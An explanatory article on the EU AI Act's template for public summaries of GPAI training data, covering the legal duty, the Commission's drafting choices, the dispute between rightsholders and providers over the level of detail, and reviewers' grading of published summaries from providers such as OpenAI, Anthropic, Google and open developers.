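# Reception of the EU AI Act template for public summaries of AI training content

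## What the law requires and what the template asks for

Since 2 August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers must write the summary on a standard template, which the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025 with an explanatory notice that gives its reasons and the rules for using the template.

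Developers had become less and less willing to disclose what they trained on. Rightsholders (authors, performers, publishers, producers and other owners of copyright or related rights) wanted to know whether their works were in the data. Days after the duty took effect, the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* that neither group was especially happy with the template. Some providers feared for their trade secrets, and many rightsholders doubted that it would help them enforce their rights.

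### The wording of the law

Article 53(1) puts four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish the summary. Only the summary has to be public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to point (d), which sets out the summary duty, so that year's revision of the Act left the duty unchanged. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations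 and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose, and some that don't meet them are.

Point (d) requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers. Nearly all other guidance on the level of detail comes from Recital 107, a paragraph in the law's preamble. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. It is meant to help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. A legitimate interest here means a stake in the training data that EU law protects.

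The phrase "sufficiently detailed" is open to dispute. The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, which supports a long disclosure. A novelist who suspects that a provider copied a particular novel needs to know about that novel, or at least about the collection that held it. But the recital also excludes technical detail, and its examples support a shorter disclosure, in which a provider might list whole collections, such as "large private or public databases or data archives", and explain the rest in narrative form. The Commission took the word "summary" to exclude any list of individual works.

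Copyright gets most of the attention, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names several other interests. People whose personal data is in a training set may learn where a provider collected it. Companies that build on a model can judge how diverse its data are and correct for gaps, and researchers can study the model's limits and risks. Businesses can see whether a provider trained on their users' data or on another company's model.

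### How the Commission drafted the template

The AI Office first held an open consultation, from 30 July to 18 September 2024, and received more than 430 responses. On 17 January 2025 it presented a draft to the working group on copyright for the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for GPAI providers. According to the slides, *Template for summary of training data* (European AI Office, 2025), providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses or the percentages in which they mix their data, while rightsholders and non-governmental organisations asked for work-by-work disclosure of every source. The AI Office proposed to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

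Participants had two weeks to reply, in 500 words at most. The Commission received comments from 111 stakeholders and discussed the draft with a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states sit, and with a working group of the European Parliament. It published the final version nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. Unlike the Code of Practice, the template is compulsory, and the Commission describes it in the *General FAQ* as the sole guidance on how to write a summary.

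### The model and the size of its training data

The template is a six-page word-processor file in three parts, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

The first part identifies the provider, its EU representative if it is based outside the EU, the exact model version, the date the model reached the EU market, and any earlier GPAI model that the provider modified to make it. The provider then describes the training data as a whole. For each modality (type of data: text, image, audio, video or other), it lists the kinds of content, such as press articles, source code or music recordings, and ticks a box for the total size.

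The boxes that providers tick to report the size of their training data cover very wide ranges. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A provider that trained on 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. The middle band runs from 1 million to 1 billion for images, and from 10,000 to 1 million hours for audio and video. These totals cover all sources together, after filtering, so readers can't tell from them how much of the data was scraped and how much was licensed.

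The provider also gives the month it last collected data, says whether training continues on newer material, and describes the languages covered, particularly the EU's official ones. It includes regional or demographic features only where the information is relevant and readily available.

### Where the data came from

The second part covers every stage of training, from pre-training to the final fine-tuning, and includes material in which nobody holds rights. It excludes documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. It covers six kinds of source, and what providers must name differs considerably between them.

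Publicly available datasets are collections compiled by third parties that anyone can download for free. A provider must name each "large" one and link to it, or describe it if no link exists. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the provider used for any one modality. The rest need only a general description.

Providers must name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of the public data they use, not 3% of the whole training set. One provider may therefore have to name a dataset smaller than those another can leave unnamed. In a hypothetical case, a provider uses 1 trillion tokens of public text in forty datasets of 25 billion tokens each. Each is 2.5% of the total, so all forty can go unnamed. A second hypothetical provider trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which only 100 billion come from public datasets. It must name a public dataset of 4 billion tokens,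 which is 4% of its public text but 0.04% of everything it trains on. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the same total, so the provider of a model trained only on text never has to name more than 33. Providers may not split a dataset to avoid naming it, but they may use many that were already small.

Private datasets fall under two rules. A provider with a commercial licence from rightsholders or their representatives says so and ticks the modalities. It does not have to name the licensor or describe the works, because the Commission reasoned that the rightsholders are parties to these contracts and already know about them. For private datasets from anyone else, such as a data broker, the provider lists the main ones by name only "if publicly known". Otherwise it describes the modality, the nature of the content (personal data or copyrighted works, for instance) and, where relevant,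 the language. So a provider that buys a large news archive from a broker, with no licence from the publishers, can describe it as copyrighted text in certain languages without naming it, as long as the deal is not publicly known.

The template has the most fields for scraped data. A crawler is a program that visits websites automatically and copies their content. The provider must name its crawlers, give their purposes and the months in which they collected data, and describe how they behave, for example how they handle paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should not access. It must also give a "comprehensive description" of the content and the types of website, and list domain names such as example.com rather than individual pages. Large firms list the top 10% of all domains, ranked by the amount of content they took from each, but the template does not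 specify a unit for measuring that amount. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A small firm must list 5% of the domains it has scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large firm and a small firm had each scraped 2 million domains, the large one would list 200,000 and the small one 1,000, or one in every 2,000. The 5% figure applies only to small firms that have scraped fewer than 20,000 domains. One that had scraped 12,000 would list 600. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list.

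This list covers only what the provider, or someone acting for it, scraped. A ready-made snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A provider that gets its web text this way must name the snapshot if it passes the 3% test, but does not have to list the domains inside it.

The template has two yes-or-no questions about user data. The first is whether the provider trained on people's exchanges with the model, and the second is whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from other services, the provider describes those services in general terms and ticks boxes for the data's modalities. Data that a business customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose does not count as user data.

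Synthetic data are the outputs of one AI model that a provider uses to train another, often by distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the older one. The provider must name any GPAI model on the market that it used for this and link to that model's summary where there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider gives information but need not name them. This includes a general description of their training data, if the provider knows what the data were and rightsholders or others may need the information. Without that requirement, a provider could train an internal model on scraped books, train the public model on the internal model's outputs, and report only synthetic data.

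Everything else goes into a sixth category, which requires only a narrative description. It includes work by paid human labellers and media that the provider digitised itself. Books that a provider bought and scanned would therefore belong here, and the provider would not have to list their titles.

### Opt-outs and illegal content

EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. The third part of the form covers these opt-outs. The provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice, which includes commitments to respect opt-outs, and describes the measures it took before and during data collection, including which opt-out signals it honours. A link to its copyright policy is welcome but optional.

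The provider also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the data or removed it, for example with blacklists, keyword filters or automated classifiers. The Commission mainly has in mind child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Providers need not reveal internal practices or trade secrets. The form does not call for the number of works removed because of an opt-out.

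Much of this differs from the January draft, and mostly in the direction of less disclosure.

| Field | Draft, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the data | Number of tokens or bytes, images, or minutes | One of three bands per modality |
| Size of each kind of source | Overall size per modality | No figure |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the public data | Those above 3% of the public data in any one modality |
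| Unlicensed private datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in this category | The main ones, if publicly known |
| Scraped domains, large firms | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10% of all domains, representative across modalities |
| Scraped domains, small firms | Top 5% or 1,000, except for models with systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000, with no exception |
| Opt-outs | Measures during collection, and removal afterwards | Measures before and during collection |

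The rule on public datasets is the clear example of a change in the opposite direction. The final template has a lower threshold and applies it to each modality separately, so a small audio collection can now qualify even when there is far more text.

### Publication, sharing and updates

A provider must publish the summary no later than the day it places the model on the EU market. The summary should appear in a clearly visible place on the provider's official website and alongside the model wherever the public can get it, such as on a download platform.

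Several models or versions can share one summary if its content would be identical for each and it names them all. If a new version of a model already on the market was trained on additional data, its summary only needs to cover that data and link to the original model's summary. The same applies to a company that modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself. Readers may therefore have to follow a chain of links to find all the published information about a model's training data.

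If a provider keeps training a model after release and the new data change what the summary should contain, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant".

### Deadlines and fines

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, a copy of the amended provision, confirms that this deadline still stands after the 2026 amendments. For these older models, a provider may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but it must state and justify them. If a new version builds on a model from before August 2025, the original's summary may not appear until 2027, and until then the public may see only the data that the provider added.

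The AI Office has been able to act against providers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and request corrections. Under Recital 108, it does not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance, so a rightsholder with a claim over a particular work has to pursue it under copyright law.

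The Commission may fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 100 billion would face a maximum fine of EUR 3 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must hear the provider before it decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

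## The dispute over how much the template should reveal

On 30 July 2025, six days after the Commission issued the template, 40 rightsholder organisations rejected it in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which also condemned the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers. The signatories include IFPI, the recording industry's federation, and organisations representing journalists, writers, literary translators, composers, actors, picture agencies, film producers, and publishers of newspapers, books and scientific journals. They opposed the template together even though many of them bargain against each other over contracts and fees.

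The signatories said the template would not deliver "sufficient" transparency about most of the works in the training data. They accused the Commission of largely ignoring the people Article 53 was meant to protect and benefiting only companies that infringe copyright. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and enforce the article "in a meaningful way", and asked the European Parliament and member states to challenge the process.

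They did not list the changes they wanted in the template. According to the European AI Office, the demand for work-by-work disclosure in the 2024 consultation covered both training data and the data that providers use to test their models.

### Why rightsholders want to know about individual works

Copyright owners mostly have to enforce their rights themselves. An owner who doesn't know that a provider copied their book can't sue or ask for a fee.

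The fullest version of this argument comes from a task force of France's Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA), which advises the culture minister. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) wrote its report, *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, to inform France's position on the template. They had seen evidence of a deadlock. When rightsholders suspected unauthorised use and asked for information, the provider told them to name the works and the places it had supposedly taken them from, which usually only the provider knows. They also argue that a market for licences can't develop while use stays hidden, because a company has little reason to pay for works it can take unnoticed.

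They concede that providers have a problem too, since it is hard to answer constant requests from millions of individuals. That is arguably a reason to publish more in the first place.

### Whether the law allows a list of works

Some providers told the French task force that the summary need only name the main data sources, since those are the examples in Recital 107. Bensamoun and Ferreira reply that these are only examples, and that under the recital the summary should also be comprehensive in scope. They judge the level of detail by the summary's purpose, so it is sufficiently detailed if rightsholders can find out from it whether a provider used their works, even if that takes billions of lines. They want the list of content to be complete, but would let the provider leave out technical details, such as how it filtered the content or split it into tokens. They compare this to publishing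 the ingredients and keeping the recipe secret, a comparison the AI Office also made a month later.

Recital 108 looks like a harder obstacle because it rules out a work-by-work assessment by the AI Office. Some stakeholders inferred that the summary can't list individual works either. Bensamoun and Ferreira answer that the recital limits what the AI Office has to check, not what a provider has to publish. The office could confirm that a list exists without checking each entry.

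The European Commission bases its opposite view on the word "summary". Before the template came out, the legal scholar Buick also understood the recital to exclude detail about individual works (*Copyright and AI training data*, 2025).

The French argument seems to show that the law permits a list of web addresses. Such a list can be very long without being technical, and nothing in the recital forbids one. But the argument does not show that the law requires one, and a file with billions of lines is hard to call a summary. The Commission's argument is also incomplete. It explains why the template does not require firms to list individual works, but not why large firms list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, since a complete list of domains would still not identify any individual work. The Commission has to rely on trade secrets to justify that cut-off.

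Even the French proposal would not have settled whether a provider used a given work. It asked for the address and collection date of every scraped page that was not openly licensed or in the public domain. Because the filtering methods would stay secret, a rightsholder who found a page on the list would know that the provider had collected the page, but not whether the provider had trained on it. Bensamoun and Ferreira accept this, and would make a provider who is challenged prove that it had not used the page.

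### What became of the 2024 blueprint

Civil society groups also wanted more detail, though much of it was different in kind. In June 2024, more than a year before the final template, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) published *Sufficiently detailed*, a blueprint for the template. They wrote it for Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

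The Commission adopted much of the blueprint's framework. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), published the same day as the rightsholders' statement, credits the blueprint with three features of the final texts: the range of legitimate interests beyond copyright, the coverage of all training stages, and the categories of data source. Open Future is judging its own influence, and others may have asked for the same things, but the overlap is easy to see. The blueprint already had separate categories for scraped data, public repositories, third-party data, user data, provider-generated data and other data.

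The Commission adopted far less of the blueprint's detail. Under the blueprint, providers would have reported the exact size of their training data, the percentage that each dataset contributed, and the proportions of different languages and regions. In the final template, they choose from three broad size bands and describe the languages. A provider can therefore report that its data includes Maltese without revealing whether Maltese makes up 1% of the text or 0.001%.

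Under the blueprint, providers would name the third party behind any licensed data and state what the licence covered and whether it was exclusive. Warso and colleagues argued that secrecy helps large developers get preferential deals and makes it harder for small ones to find good data. The Commission justified asking for so little by saying that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. That reason does not cover rival start-ups, which are not parties to the contracts, and often does not cover authors whose publishers have licensed a whole catalogue. The French task force sided with the providers on this point. Bensamoun and Ferreira found it paradoxical that companies announce such deals in the press and then call the list of them a trade secret, but concluded that the law protects the list. They asked only that providers disclose whether agreements exist, which is close to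 what the final template requires.

The largest cut was to data processing. The blueprint had fields for the provider's legal basis for using personal data and for how it labelled, filtered, sampled and anonymised its data, including the cut-off values that decided what went in. The final template covers only how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Open Future warned that a company could comply by writing that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". A researcher studying gender bias could not tell from such an answer whether the provider had filtered for balance, and people could not tell whether it had anonymised their social media posts. The Commission says that how providers curate their data is commercially sensitive, and the French task force agreed that filtering methods should stay out of a public document.

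Critics of the template wanted different kinds of information. A novelist looking for one book needs a long list of sources and would learn little from filtering thresholds. Someone who studies bias could do without most of the web addresses but needs proportions and processing methods.

### The rule on scraped domains

The final template requires large firms to name more scraped websites than the blueprint did. The blueprint proposed listing the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains for each modality, with a weight for each domain. The final template requires the top 10%, with no upper limit, but omits the weights.

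Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, supports the blueprint in its post *EU Training Data Transparency*, which gives figures that help to judge such lists. FineWeb, a public collection of web text from 2024, contains pages from 4 million domains. The top 1,000 account for 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. Google DeepMind published such a list in 2021, naming the 20 largest domains in its MassiveWeb dataset, which together supplied 15% of the data.

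A fairly short list can therefore reveal a lot about the kind of text a model was trained on. It is much less useful to the owner of a small website. If a small firm had scraped the same 4 million domains and listed the top 1,000 by number of pages, the owners of the other 3,999,000 would not find their sites on the list, although those sites supplied 87% of the pages.

The meaning of the 10% rule is also in dispute. Both the blueprint and the AI Office's January 2025 draft called for a separate list for each modality. The final template instead requires the list to be drawn up "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". It does not define "representative", and without a unit of size it is unclear how to compare a text with a picture.

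A hypothetical provider scraped text from 900,000 domains and images from another 100,000. Each text domain supplied 1,000 pages totaling 5 megabytes, and each image domain supplied 200 pictures totaling 500 megabytes. The provider has to list 100,000 of these domains, and how it interprets the rule determines which ones.

| How the provider draws up the list | Text domains listed | Image domains listed |
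|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, top 10% of each | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| One ranking by file size | 0 | 100,000 |
| One ranking by number of pages or pictures | 100,000 | 0 |
| Each modality's share of the list matches its share of total file size | about 8,300 | about 91,700 |
| Each modality's share of the list matches its share of all pages and pictures | about 97,800 | about 2,200 |

A list with no text domains or no image domains is hard to call representative, so publishing one would be risky. The proportional lists are easier to defend because each reflects the make-up of the data by some measure. But a provider that counted pages and pictures would name about 2,200 image sites, compared with 10,000 under separate rankings. If it used file size instead, it would name fewer than 1% of its text sites.

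Open Future warned that companies could choose whichever measure let them disclose least. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported the same confusion in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, writing on 8 August that the Commission was preparing further guidance but declined to comment. The European Commission repeats the 10% rule in its *General FAQ* without stating whether it applies to each modality separately.

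This would be among the easiest complaints about the template to fix. The Commission could return to the wording of its draft. In the hypothetical case, every version of the list has 100,000 entries, so separate rankings would not make providers disclose more domains.

### Trade secrets, cost and answers on request

According to the European AI Office, providers argued in the 2024 consultation that too much detail would harm their competitive position and could expose security weaknesses. They wanted trade secrets to be interpreted broadly. The month before the template came out, the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2025) told the Commission that the "right implementation" of the GPAI rules, including the template, would be key to the EU's ambition to become an "AI continent".

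Developers had made similar arguments before. Buick recounts that in 2023 OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for disclosing almost nothing about GPT-4's training data. He finds both reasons weak. He argues that protecting a company from imitators is only sometimes in the public interest, and that restricting access to the finished model's parameters would be a more direct safeguard against dangerous people building powerful models. He notes a widespread suspicion that developers mainly want to avoid copyright claims.

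The trade secrets argument is stronger than this history suggests. EU law can protect information as a secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if each component is public. Anyone can visit the websites on a provider's list, but choosing them may have taken years, and a competitor who saw the whole list could skip much of that work.

Bensamoun and Ferreira reply that the addresses a crawler visited show what the provider collected before filtering, not what it kept. They add that secrecy is hard to claim for a public archive like Common Crawl, and that the EU's trade secrets directive leaves room for laws that require companies to disclose such secrets in the public interest. The first reply works for the French proposal but less well for the final template, whose list covers only domains with content that the provider used in training. That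 makes the list better evidence for rightsholders, but also more revealing to competitors.

The European Commission's explanatory notice presents the template as a balance between fundamental rights. The template requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. To protect trade secrets, it requires less detail about private datasets than about public ones. The French task force wanted the level of detail to depend on legal risk instead, with little required for openly licensed works and much more for sources that might contain pirated works. The Commission's approach protects trade secrets better, but it can leave rightsholders with the least information about the sources that worry them most.

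Another objection is cost. Buick points out that titles and authors' names are often wrong or missing in scraped material. Supplying them for every work would be expensive and might drive out smaller developers. This is a strong argument against a catalogue of titles but a weaker one against a list of web addresses, and Bensamoun and Ferreira asked for other identifiers only where they already exist. The Commission also cites the burden on small firms as its reason for letting them list fewer domains.

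The Commission's recommendation that providers answer requests about unlisted domains is a sensible way to keep their selection of websites secret, since a yes or no about one website reveals very little of it. But providers are free to refuse, and the recommendation covers only works that rightsholders themselves made available on a particular domain, which excludes a novelist whose book was copied from a pirate site. The Commission also notes that courts can order disclosure in infringement cases, but a rightsholder usually needs some evidence of copying before bringing one.

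### Whether fuller disclosure would help creators

Several scholars doubt that a longer summary would help creators much. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the goals of disclosure laws with the information each goal requires. They find that general statements about copyrighted data are too vague for creators, who need to be able to submit a work and learn whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires that, and someone with access to the data would still have to verify the answers.

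Knowing that a provider used a work may not be enough either. Buick argues that disclosure can only help people enforce existing copyright law. If a provider trained its model in a country that allows copying works for training, on the conventional view it infringed no copyright there or in the EU, and the author would learn of the use but be unable to stop it. Developers also can't negotiate separately with the owners of millions of works, so Buick expects them to sign licences with publishers and other large owners instead. He expects publishers to make authors give up their right to opt out, and little of the money to reach individual authors. If he is right, some of the 40 organisations that signed the joint statement have much more to gain from disclosure than others.

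Buick still considers transparency necessary, and his argument gives only weak support to a template that reveals little. Some rightsholders do have enforceable claims and need the information to pursue them. He also notes that providers' EU disclosures could help rightsholders sue or negotiate in other countries.

It is also uncertain whether disclosure changes how developers behave. Shen and colleagues compare it with nutrition labels on American food. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the responsible agencies later gave up on random checks. Shen and colleagues also cite research on 18 other disclosure policies, which often failed because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. The comparison is imperfect, because shoppers read food labels in a hurry, whereas collecting societies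 and researchers have the time and software to study a long summary. But laboratories can test food to check its label, and outsiders have no comparable way to check a list of sources against data they can't see.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that this debate leaves out the sociologist's question of why developers choose their data. In his view, knowing what a dataset contains does not tell people why a company included that material or how they could contest the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but the public doesn't know how those crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. The 2024 blueprint called for providers' criteria for selecting starting pages and links, but the final template does not.

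## What reviewers found in the published summaries

In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future looked for training-content summaries for three new model families (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series) and found none. Each company had written only a short passage about training data in its model documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints all three passages.

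OpenAI's passage is a single sentence that mentions information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Mistral adds that it trained on users' exchanges with its own products. Google covers most of the template's categories, including crawled, licensed and synthetic data, but doesn't name any dataset, crawler or website. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

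Open Future also predicted that complete summaries would contain nearly identical lists of scraped domains, because large developers all train on roughly the same public data. OpenAI and Google have since published summaries, but without the lists needed to test this.

### The first five documents

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin made the first systematic search in January 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, technical reports and legal pages by hand, but found none. They then used an index of open-source models to look further, and found four summaries and a fifth document that looked like one.

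To grade the summaries, the reviewers broke the template down into 242 questions. For example, the single field for the provider's name and contact details became four questions: whether the provider gives a name, whether the name identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether these lead somewhere more specific than a general address. The section on scraped data has 46 questions and the one on user data has 14.

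An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate, then multiplies the points by a weight between 1 and 25, based on how important the lab considers the question. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. Questions that don't apply are left out of the score, so a provider that used no crawlers doesn't lose points for not naming any.

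Each summary receives a percentage score and a letter grade. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the minimum score at 95% for an A+, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C and 40% for a D+, and anything under 25% is an F. The lab describes a C+ document as "somewhat transparent and useful" and a C document as neither transparent nor useful.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
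| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Microsoft's result needs a caveat, because Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that its file was meant as a summary under Article 53. Microsoft had called the file a "data summary" without mentioning the AI Act. Microsoft also doesn't owe a summary for Phi-4 until August 2027, because it released the model in December 2024. The file was still poor. In answer to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

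In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the other four "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". Their scores can't show this, because they measure the quality of a document and not whether it satisfies the law. They make a stronger practical point, that a large company can fill in the form if small teams can.

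### From five documents to eighty

Several large developers published their first summaries shortly before the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July, although the model had been on the EU market since November 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab published its new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It had graded 38 of the 39 summaries. Most received about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them and was still evaluating the other 16. The tracker also listed 46 models that the lab believed should have a summary but for which it could find none.

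Of the 64 graded summaries, 15 received a B or better for transparency, 46 received a C+ or C, and 3 received a lower grade. The usefulness grades were worse: 11 summaries received a B or better, 26 received a C+ or C, and 27 received a D+ or lower. Open developers scored much better than the large companies.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models thought to lack a summary |
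|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Hugging Face and SpeakLeash | 8 | A+ to B+ | A+ to C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ to C | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C+ to C | C | 0 |
| ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent | 7 | C+ to D+ | C to D | 0 |

The number of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. Google has the most missing, with 14, but one of these is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google lists as covered by its Gemini 3 Pro summary. The AI Accountability Lab also accepts that OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if it built that model on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The lab still plans to treat such models as separate.

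The list may also be too short. In August the lab found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named several other Chinese providers that had recently released models. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have published summaries since. The December tracker doesn't include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot or Xiaomi, even among providers with missing summaries.

### What providers wrote about scraped websites

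The template asks large firms to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. The AI Accountability Lab reported that, in August, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The large developers instead describe the types of websites.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives a collection period from March 2024 to July 2026. In the field for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites, and adds that "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net are included". More than 100 million registered names end in .com, so a website owner learns almost nothing from this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the section on scraped data 65.27% for transparency, partly because it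 describes the crawler well, but only 24.1% for usefulness.

OpenAI wrote its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a month after enforcement began, and its answer is much the same. The domain field mentions "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with legal and government resources, document-hosting services, community sites and regional portals. The only crawler named is GPTBot, but the collection period starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the dates can't describe OpenAI's own crawling alone.

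Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has even less detail. Google describes its most relevant domains as "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and links to a general list of its crawlers. In the field for large public datasets, it gives nearly the same description and names no datasets.

A newspaper publisher could not tell from the three answers whether any of these companies had scraped its site. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. The lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary that would help check the claim.

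The lab has found 41 more summaries since August, so a smaller provider may have listed its domains by now. OpenAI's September summary shows that one of the largest providers did not immediately change its practice when enforcement began.

Open developers can often avoid the question because they rely on datasets that others have compiled. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for Apertus 1.5, lists 18 large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, with links and licence notes. It also reports about 17 trillion tokens of text, although the template requires only a size range. Someone with enough technical skill could download much of this data and search it for a particular work.

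But even this summary has a gap in the section on scraped data. The institute ticked "yes" when asked whether it used crawlers, but gave no crawler name, collection period or domain. The tick may be a mistake, as everything else in the document suggests that the institute used ready-made collections.

### Other recurring problems

The AI Accountability Lab had trouble finding the summaries. It came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Kieran Maynard, who built a public dataset of the summaries independently of the lab, had the same difficulty. His *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* covers eleven models from seven providers. He notes that there is no central register and that providers use several different formats. He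 had to extract the SmolLM3 summary from the source code of an interactive web page.

Maynard listed Anthropic among the developers that had described their training data only in prose and not on the template. However, Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, six days before OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, which his dataset included. He seems to have missed Anthropic's summary despite a determined search.

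The summaries also often omit which snapshots of Common Crawl the provider used. The snapshots are dated, so website owners who knew which ones were used could look for their site in them. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl but not the snapshots. Website owners can also block a crawler in robots.txt if they know its name, but Mistral had not named its crawlers when the lab reviewed its summaries in August.

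Readers also often can't tell which models a summary covers. Google's covers Gemini 3 Pro and a family that includes at least seven later models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google gives January 2025 as the latest date of data collection and adds that it "may periodically update models after this date", so a reader can't tell whether Gemini 3.5 Flash was trained on newer material. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

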